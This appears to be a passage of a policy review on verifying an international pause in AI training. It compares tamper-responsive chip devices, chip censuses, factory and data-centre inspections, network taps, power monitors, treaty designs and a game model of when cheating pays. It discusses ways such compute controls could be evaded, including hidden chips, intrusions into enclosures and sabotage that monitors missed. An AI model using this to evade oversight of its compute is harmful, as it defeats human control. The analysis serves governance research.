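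These figures assume that the tests expose every compromised device in the sample. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to do the most thorough scans on only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors scanned one in ten, and only these scans could reveal the backdoor, the chance of finding it in a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%. Some backdoors are also tiny, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite one that relies on a hidden capacitor.

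Sampling also finds only the chips that differ from the design. If the design itself had a weakness, every chip would have it and every scan would match the design.

### How much of this could anyone prove?

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that provably cannot break its rules. This is realistic for the guarantee processor's firmware and logic, because engineers can describe a digital system exactly and prove what it will do. In his talk, Dalrymple cited HACMS, a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. AI provers should make such proofs easier. O'Gara and colleagues still think that proving every component secure in all relevant circumstances would probably be infeasible, so they would concentrate on the most critical ones.

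Proofs of this kind would help against the attacks that spread most easily. Once someone has found a flaw in the firmware, exploiting it on a million chips may take little more effort than exploiting it on one. Physical attacks are slower because someone has to work on each enclosure.

The enclosure is much harder to prove secure. Aarne and Petrie describe physical defences as "much less amenable to formal verification", and Dalrymple calls securing hardware against physical attack "less clearly possible" than securing software. A proof that an enclosure is secure has to start from a description of the ways someone might get in, and nobody can be sure the description is complete. Guaranteed safe AI has the same problem, because its proofs rely on world models that may also be incomplete.

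Dalrymple is nevertheless optimistic. Anything that leaves a closed space has to cross its surface, so he thinks it should be physically possible to list every way that information could escape and mask each one with noise. He would also put sensors on the surface to detect every way of breaking through it. This is a reasonable argument that a secure enclosure could exist, but it does not show that engineers have found every route in or out, or that their sensors could distinguish a careful intrusion from ordinary heat and vibration.

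Tegmark and Omohundro would include the physics in the proof. They propose a formal model of tamper detection, with sensors for quantities such as temperature, electromagnetic fields and pressure. An exact rule would determine when the device warns the rest of the network and when it deletes its secrets. They would also like to quantify how reliable the sensors are and put bounds on the error that comes from treating a physical object as a computation. Ideally, someone would prove that the device detects "every physically possible attack".

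Part of this looks achievable. Engineers could prove, for example, that the device always erases its keys within a millisecond of receiving an abnormal sensor reading. That would rule out many design mistakes, but not an intrusion that kept every reading normal. To rule out such an intrusion, engineers would need an accurate model of the materials, the sensors and the attacker's tools. O'Gara and colleagues report that those tools are becoming cheaper and more sophisticated, so the model could go out of date while the chips were still in use.

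Tegmark and Omohundro list these as open problems but also describe a more modest goal, a design "provably safe against specified levels of attack". O'Gara and colleagues similarly define tamper-proof to mean that tampering is beyond the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. Such a claim would be useful, and red teams could test it. But it would depend on estimates of what attackers can do, making it closer to a security rating than to a mathematical guarantee.

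This limitation is more serious for a permanent gate than for a temporary brake. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that physical security has to be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary, and a gate might have to withstand one. A brake on training has to withstand only people, and only until other states can notice a breach and respond. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes guards, access controls and inspections of the wiring around existing AI hardware, which would avoid relying on the inside of the chip or inspecting the silicon in detail.

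## What must be controlled outside the chips, and could that be enough on its own?

Even if nobody could break a flexHEG device, a state could cheat on a pause by training a model on chips that don't have one. No AI chip sold so far has one. A state could also make new chips without the device in a secret factory, divert a shipment on its way to a registered data centre, or pool gaming graphics cards. To close these gaps, states would have to keep track of chips, factories and data centres.

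That work might be enough to hold a pause without any special chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a pause that would begin this way. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt until developers can build superintelligence safely.

### Counting the chips that already exist

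About 20 million AI chips were in data centres in July 2026, according to a count by the research firm Epoch AI, reported by the New York Times and quoted in *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter. The total should double about every nine months, reaching about 28 million by early December.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers also count H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million.

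A census of these chips would have to be almost complete to support a pause. Suppose there are 20 million H100-equivalents and a cheating state can run its chips at half their peak speed. If inspectors find 99% of the chips, they miss 200,000, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. If they find 99.9%, the 20,000 they miss would need nearly four months. If they find 99.99%, the 2,000 they miss would need about three years, but could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

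These figures assume that one project has all the missing chips. In practice, many would be scattered across universities and small companies, where they would be much less dangerous. But a government that hid chips would presumably keep them together.

Putting devices on new chips doesn't solve this. If every new chip had one and the total stock kept doubling every nine months, unequipped chips would fall to an eighth of the stock in 27 months, but their number might barely fall. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Old chips typically go out of service after a few years, but a state that planned to cheat could keep some in storage.

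Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. Manufacturers could then recall some of the chips and retrofit them with devices, and inspectors would monitor the rest. Aarne and Petrie expect very high coverage with little difficulty, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. They admit that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that no secret government data centre exists.

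They think the unaccounted-for chips would be few enough to matter no more than consumer hardware, but they don't give a number.

Inspectors could also look for the data centres themselves. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI describes using satellite images, public permits and other open sources to track 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total, roughly a sixth of the world's supply at the time. Intelligence agencies should be able to do better. Scher and colleagues think the agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

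Small sites are hard to find partly because they use little electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 13 megawatts, but one with 1,000 would need only 1.3, which could look like an ordinary industrial load. The smaller site could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days.

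### Factories, shipments and gaming cards

New chips are much easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and probably runs the most common process at two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that these chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. A state would find it very hard to reproduce this supply chain in secret.

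Inspectors could follow chips from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and, in some cases, to X-ray vehicles as they left. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking factory machines so that they can make only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change.

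However, a country with its own chip industry could refuse to add the devices, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop it. China already has an emerging supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. Factory monitoring would reveal the refusal, but other states would then have to respond.

Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of data centres, factories, some of the machines in them, and chips both with and without flexHEG. Inspectors would make random visits to check, for example, that a chip was still with its registered owner or that a data centre had no undeclared cluster. States could do without a registry only if the flexHEG devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and nobody was worried about chips without them. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on flexHEG.

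A registry would also need to follow chips in transit. American export controls show how hard this is when the receiving country doesn't cooperate. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 version defined AI chips well enough to end most legal workarounds, but buyers then turned to smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported that about 80,500 of the 115,000 chips were meant for a single state-owned site in Xinjiang. At half its peak speed, that site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but local authorities evidently thought they could get them.

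MIRI's draft would require 14 days' notice of any transfer and allow inspectors to watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not keep chips uncounted by reporting them broken. Chips that can prove their location would also help.

Millions of people own gaming cards, and no government could realistically recall them. Aarne and Petrie would exempt these cards, even though Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically slower at AI work than its data-centre chips. They argue that a state or large company buying huge numbers would attract attention, and that home computers linked over the internet will probably never be able to train very powerful models. If necessary, governments could put a small tax on features that make consumer chips useful in clusters, such as fast networking.

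This argument is convincing for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but less so for a cap of 10²⁴. If a gaming card were half as fast as an H100 and ran at half its peak speed, about 1,500 cards could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month. A front company could buy that many without dominating the market.

Intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from the records. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for unexplained buildings, front companies, and AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency has relied on similar help from its members, including with Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

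Whistleblowers could help most with projects inside military sites, where foreign agencies have little access. MIRI's draft would give them anonymous channels, cancel any contract that forbade them to report a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. A secret training project needs skilled staff, some of whom might fear its results. But nobody can say how likely any one of them is to come forward, so it is hard to count on this.

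### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their full draft agreement in November 2025 and presented a shorter version, with the same main limits on training, at a 2026 conference. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

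The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to provide the code and give the inspectors' organisation supervised access to the data. It could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

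These limits are strict enough that the draft would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict how dangerous a model will be before training it, and because better methods would keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

Countries would have 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would submit a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days.

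Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, running at half its peak speed in a fast number format, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who secretly linked 50 of these clusters, with $25 million in chips, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft would forbid linking them, but inspectors would not monitor the individual clusters.

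The draft would therefore also restrict research, including work on training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the cap would weaken quickly, and in about two and a half years the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to one.

To prevent this, governments would ban or closely monitor research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which would make this oversight manageable. A few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

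The draft's research ban has few equivalents in the flexHEG proposals, and it addresses a weakness that no chip can fix. But it would complicate a provable-safety programme, because some of the programme's research, such as extracting algorithms from neural networks, could make AI cheaper or more capable. Officials would have to decide case by case whether to allow that research.

The draft is also out of date on one important point. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. Less than a year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI systems can do much of this research, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would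 require more invasive measures. An agreement signed now would probably need those measures from the start.

A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection would also need a consensus of the executive council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies, but this veto is a serious gap in a plan that relies so heavily on inspections.

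### Watching the data centre instead of the chip

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the easiest thing to verify is that the chips are switched off. MIRI's draft would require this wherever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking their work are not ready. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

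A shutdown could enforce a very short pause with little technology, but a long one would be extremely expensive. A shutdown would also stop the AI systems that provable-safety researchers want to use to write proofs.

Some useful checks are simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch the footage. Inspectors could also install their own cameras inside to check that nobody added, removed or modified chips, though cameras would not show what the chips were computing.

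Scher and colleagues mention limiting that by connecting the chips with slow cables. Like RAND's fixed sets, slow cables would make large training runs impractical while leaving most existing AI services available, but they wouldn't require a new chip design.

Network taps, like those that Cankaya and colleagues propose, could provide more detail. A tap usually copies data by splitting off some of the light in an optical fibre. In the design from *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors randomly select some of the hashed records, and computers with no outside connection repeat the work and compare the results.

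Random sampling keeps the cost down, but a tap records only the traffic on its cable, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to rule out work done entirely inside a server.

Taps also create a risk of espionage. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or power sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. To protect the operator's secrets, they suggest checking the data in a secure facility that both sides help to guard. Its walls might need metal shielding to block radio signals, and guards the operator trusts would search people for storage devices as they left.

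Engineers still have to show that taps can work at the scale of an AI data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several open questions, including whether splitting the light would leave a signal too weak to use without amplification, and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only runs models.

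Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on verifying that chips only run approved models. This kind of verification could support a complete halt to training. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but would allow some training to continue. The distinction matters for provable safety because Tegmark and Omohundro expect newly trained neural networks to discover many of the algorithms they want to verify.

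Power sensors could supplement the taps. Kimpson's monitor reads the current in a GPU's supply cable, so it needs nothing on the chip, but it does need a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of later idle time. These alarms at least make an incomplete recording obvious, but the monitor missed the sabotage described earlier.

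Several groups propose starting with audits of AI companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips depends on these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

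Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough for a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large shift, such as their example of a company cutting capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, but not to verify compliance with a strict cap. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under six weeks at half their peak speed.

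*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic. It concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is a reasonable estimate, but verification without special chips can still require new hardware. One of the report's schemes would require states to build verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

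### How the two approaches compare

The table compares flexHEG with a combination of MIRI's draft and the data-centre checks:

| | FlexHEG devices | Controls outside the chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow, because states need a finished design and then enough chips that carry it | A shutdown could begin at once; MIRI's draft allows 120 days to gather the chips; network taps need more development |
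| **Intrusiveness** | Potentially low, although early devices would still need inspections and a registry | High, with inspectors on site, approval of medium-sized runs and interviews with researchers |
| **Secrecy preserved** | Potentially high, because a device can sign a conclusion without revealing the model | Lower under MIRI's draft, which opens training code and data to inspectors; taps with isolated checking could reveal less |
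| **Cost** | Research, new chips and some loss of performance | Little new technology at first, but lasting costs for inspections, relocated clusters and idle chips |
| **Ability to stop an open breakout** | Could disable the chips if the enclosures held | Can't disable the chips, but gives other states a warning and known targets |

A flexHEG regime that had to rule out secret training anywhere would also need most of the controls in the right-hand column, because chips with flexHEG provide no information about chips without it. A pause based on outside controls could start without flexHEG, so states that want a pause soon should begin with the census and with controls at factories and data-centre entrances, whatever they think of flexHEG.

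Outside controls are weakest when a state openly breaks the agreement. If a state expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a training run there could pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 23 days. Other states would have very little time to decide what to do, although passing the cap would not immediately produce superintelligence.

MIRI's draft relies on deterrence. Other countries would normally begin with sanctions and diplomacy, but as a last resort they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. Gathering the chips into known places would make such attacks easier. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would also put states in a position of "mutually assured compute destruction".

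This might deter a small country, but it is much harder to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's data centres without risking a wider war. Scher and colleagues consider the safer alternative of dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But they prefer to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and they think monitoring could work.

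A tamper-responsive device could in principle stop a breakout without an attack, which is the best argument for building one. But it depends on an enclosure that can withstand a state's engineers, and nobody has demonstrated one.

Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if states trust each other enough. Each state would have to trust foreign inspectors near its most valuable models and believe that its rival was unlikely to leave the agreement openly. Better taps and secure checking facilities could reduce the need to trust the inspectors, but they would do nothing to stop a rival from leaving.

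Scher and colleagues also want on-chip devices eventually. Under their draft, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections.

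## Who would set the rules, and would states keep to them?

A state that puts flexHEG devices on its chips might give other states power over its data centres, and how much power depends on the agreement it signs. Under a verification agreement, the devices only produce evidence. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing evidence, the others retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too. Under a ruleset agreement, the devices block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

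Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably last longer than a ruleset agreement, even though the ruleset agreement looks stronger. Their main reason is what happens when somebody finds a way to cheat.

### How each kind of agreement could collapse

A verification agreement leaves every chip able to do forbidden work, so if the agreement collapses, states can switch all their chips to that work at once. A million chips, each running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two days. Aarne and Petrie call this spare capacity a "compute overhang" and warn that it could set off a very fast and dangerous race.

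A ruleset agreement prevents this as long as the devices work, because a government that changes its mind still can't rewrite the rules on its chips. But if a state secretly finds a software flaw that unlocks all its chips, its rivals' chips are still capped, and the rivals may need a long time to find their own way around the cap. If every rule change requires the cheating state's signature, that state can also refuse to sign the update that would lift the cap for its rivals. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could resume training the day they discovered the cheating.

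The two kinds of agreement can be combined. Devices could block the most dangerous training, while states shared safety-test results for other powerful models. Licences could also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a state claims to have lost chips that it has hidden. If those chips needed a licence to run, the authorities could stop issuing licences for them. This would not harm a state that really had lost its chips.

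### Who would sign

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any new ruleset. This prevents one group of states from using the rules against another. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is not worried at all.

Smaller states might share one seat as a collective approver, since they would have little bargaining power alone. According to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and 15% is in China. The paper warns that other countries would use hardware they could not govern, and suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN carry out some of the checks.

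The alternative is a supermajority, in which a new ruleset needs k of n votes. States could then act against a reluctant minority, but they could also gang up on one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only their rival uses or forcing the leader in AI to share its technology. A state needs more than n − k votes to block new rules by itself. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few.) If there are ten votes and a ruleset needs seven, a state with four votes has a veto. Major states would probably insist on having enough votes for a veto, so each one's approval would in effect be required.

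### If the parties disagree about ending a pause

Suppose that A, B and C are the only approvers, and that they have signed a training cap that is about to expire. The outcome depends on how many of them want to lift it and on the procedure they chose at the start:

| Procedure | Only A wants to end the pause | A and B want to end it, but C doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **All three must sign any new or renewed rules** | All chips lock at expiry | All chips lock at expiry |
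| **As above, but any one state can extend the current rules** | The pause continues | The pause continues |
| **As above, but an extension needs two states** | The pause continues | All chips lock unless someone gives way |
| **Any two states can change the rules** | The pause continues | The pause ends |
| **All three must sign, but expired chips revert to a fallback ruleset** | Large training runs stay blocked, while small or pre-approved jobs continue | The same |
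| **All three must sign, rules never expire and updates are optional** | The pause continues | The pause continues |
| **Each state makes its own binding commitment** | A's cap lapses, and B and C decide whether to renew theirs | The caps of A and B lapse, and C decides whether to renew |

Most of these procedures favour whoever wants the pause to continue. That suits a provable-safety plan, since nobody knows how long the proofs will take. But it also gives states a good reason not to sign, because one rival could keep them out of frontier AI indefinitely.

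When all the chips lock, the pause becomes a general shutdown, and the state that can best survive without AI has the most leverage. A fallback ruleset makes deadlock much less harmful because existing services can keep running. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement where the veto covers only chips for AI research and development. They doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on frontier research, though they note that some people might welcome such a veto on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need everyone's consent.

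Limits on future rules could reassure a state that fears a permanent pause. Aarne and Petrie think it would be hard to write a precise rule against, say, favouring particular states. A limit on the number of extensions would be much easier to define, because the device would only have to count them. The states would also have to sign the post-pause rules in advance, or the chips would lock when the extensions ran out.

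Binding commitments avoid the need for a joint rule-making body, but they end if one side declines to renew them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states promise to renew well before the expiry date, so that a state planning to leave would reveal its intentions early. Two rivals could start by taking turns committing some of their chips, so that neither has to commit all of its chips first.

### When would cheating pay?

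Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to test whether an agreement would hold. Two rival blocs have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one side detects cheating, it also abandons the rules, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both. The model uses these values:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- Winning the race is worth W.
- Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0.
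- The race ends in catastrophe with probability p.
- If it doesn't, the side that cheated first wins with probability q.

The cheat gets W only if there is no catastrophe and it wins, so its expected payoff is W(1 − p)q. Its rival's is W(1 − p)(1 − q). Cheating doesn't pay as long as W(1 − p)q < 1, which is the same as:

q < 1 / (W(1 − p))

If this holds for both sides, neither gains by cheating while the other complies. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country that advances alone keeps its advantage because the other continues to pause.

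Aarne and Petrie take W as 1.5 and p as 10%, which gives a limit of 1/1.35, or about 74%. The summary by Petrie and colleagues rounds this to 75%. At exactly 75%, the cheat's payoff is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01, so cheating would be slightly better than complying. In the main text of their study, Aarne and Petrie put the value of winning at 1.5 times the status quo or more, but the model requires it to be 1.5 times or less.

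The table shows how the limit changes with the other two numbers:

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Cheating pays if the cheat's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Whether the agreement holds depends most on how much each side wants to win. If W rises from 1.5 to 2, a state needs only slightly better than even odds of winning to gain from cheating. If W is above about 2.2 and p is still 10%, a state would gain from cheating even if its rival's fast response left it with no head start.

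W is also the hardest number to estimate. Aarne and Petrie think it would be near 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. There is slightly more evidence for the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised this to 10% because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than average and could also cause a war. But the model depends on what the leaders of each state believe.

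If a race is dangerous enough, even a side that is certain to win (q = 1) would be worse off cheating. This happens when p is above 1 − 1/W. The appendix gives the condition as p above 1/W, which is the same when W is 2 but far too low when W is larger. If W is 4, the correct threshold is 75%. At a 30% chance of catastrophe, the agreement would count as safe under the printed condition, but a side with even odds of winning would get 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 by cheating, more than the 1 it would get by keeping the agreement.

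In the model, verification might also be more stable than enforcement. Under verification, fast detection should keep q close to 50%, and the cheat's payoff is 0.68 on Aarne and Petrie's assumptions. Under enforcement, a cheat might unlock its own chips while its rival's stay bound, which could raise q to 90% and the payoff to 1.2. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours would be enough to win. They thought this implausible in April 2025, but it becomes more plausible as AI systems take over more AI research.

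The same calculation applies to the decision to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The follower could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The leader might also join without concessions if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%.

Followers have a reason to bargain early. A leader might promise only to avoid technologies that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, the leader could keep advancing under that promise until unforeseen technologies made the follower's remaining leverage much weaker. The follower would therefore prefer a limit on AI capabilities, while the leader would much prefer the narrower promise.

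### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie list several limitations of the model. One is that it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most states would rather lose to other people than to a hostile AI system. This makes cheating look riskier than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 74% to 68%.

The model also predicts that a state would never cheat when p is high enough, however sure it was of winning. In reality, a state with a big enough lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, which would lower p. The model also leaves out partial victories and smaller disasters, though Aarne and Petrie think expected values can represent most of these.

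The model's treatment of cheating is a bigger problem for a real pause. In the model, a state either complies or cheats, and any detected breach ends the agreement. Real breaches would include refusing one inspection or quietly studying how to break the devices, and an agreement that ended over any such incident would not last long. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a graduated response, starting with extra monitoring and a chance to fix the problem. A state that persisted would lose its certification and some access to governed computing, and a serious case would go to an international enforcement body. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. But discovering one secret data centre would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

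They expect their general conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. That seems reasonable for the direction of each effect, but harder to accept for the 74% figure, which depends heavily on a guess about W.

### Leaving by making new chips

A state bound by a ruleset can't unlock its existing chips without breaking the devices, but if it has the factories, it can make new chips that lack the devices. Even a ruleset agreement can therefore only slow a state's departure and, as Petrie and colleagues concede, cannot bind every state permanently.

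How much slower depends on the cap. Suppose a state begins making 20,000 unequipped chips a month, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs every finished batch at half speed. It would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a little over three months after production began. The first month's batch alone could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. Other states would have some time to respond before the larger run finished but very little before the smaller one finished.

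The remaining states might also find their own chips still locked. If every approver has to sign a change, the departing state can withhold its signature and keep the others bound by the old cap. The agreement would need a way to remove a departing state's key without its consent, but a majority could misuse that power to expel a state that had merely disagreed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading chip production so that no state or bloc could make chips on its own. They point out that in 2025 no country had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Keeping it that way would make leaving the agreement much harder, but states would have to accept lasting dependence on their rivals.

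### Backdoors and kill switches

Chipmakers and governments already argue about whether chips should contain such mechanisms. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages and was found by researchers to have serious flaws.

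Nvidia was under pressure from both the United States and China. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act left room for later measures such as remote kill switches. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* adds that the regulator summoned the company after the United States lifted its restrictions on selling the chip.

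Nvidia denied the accusation. Whether or not Chinese officials believed it, the episode shows how they might react to an American chip that actually had an off-switch.

Part of Nvidia's argument doesn't apply to flexHEG. Reber objects to secret access and to controls with a single point of failure, but a flexHEG device would have a published design and could require signatures from several states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this signature requirement to nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to activate them. Reber also objects to any permanent control that the owner cannot remove. Enforcement requires such a control, so supporters of a ruleset have to defend it openly. A device configured only for verification largely avoids this objection.

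Aarne and Petrie suggest another protection against abuse of remote shutdown. A chip could keep running with a licence from any one of several major states, so all of them would have to agree before anyone could switch it off. This would also make a pause much harder to enforce, because any one of those states could block it by continuing to license every chip.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

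Controls built for safety could also serve other purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researcher Jai Vipra's warning that governments could use hardware controls to monitor and shut down activity they merely find inconvenient, including the business of companies they don't favour. It also cites Lennart Heim's concern that even American allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

Aarne and Petrie reply that verification is always deliberate, since the user knows what the device is about to disclose and can refuse. They would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices, and they suggest that states write these limits into national laws or constitutions. Their reply deals well with secret surveillance but less well with open coercion, because Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could compel users to disclose information. A cloud company that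 could lose its licence by refusing would have little choice.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes adding tamper-evident logs of every licence and enforcement action, and giving civil-society groups seats on the oversight body with the right to challenge its decisions. Rules would also expire unless states periodically renewed them. The logs could also help a pause, because if devices accepted only signatures that appeared in a shared log, a state could not secretly extend old rules for its own data centres.

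Sovereignty is harder to protect, because a ruleset works by taking some decisions away from national governments. Aarne and Petrie argue that governments convinced AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and give more countries a say. That is true only if several countries hold the keys. If one government or company held them, the devices would concentrate power even more than today's export controls do.

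### What leaders were saying in autumn 2026

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026) argues that the two countries could still agree on when to slow down. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have them choose warning signs in advance, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own or a sudden jump in computing use, and slow or stop specified work when those signs appeared. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the rational choice. In the stability model, this means keeping q low.

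Wagman thinks neither government would benefit from losing control of AI, but this is an inference about Beijing's interests, not an offer from Beijing.

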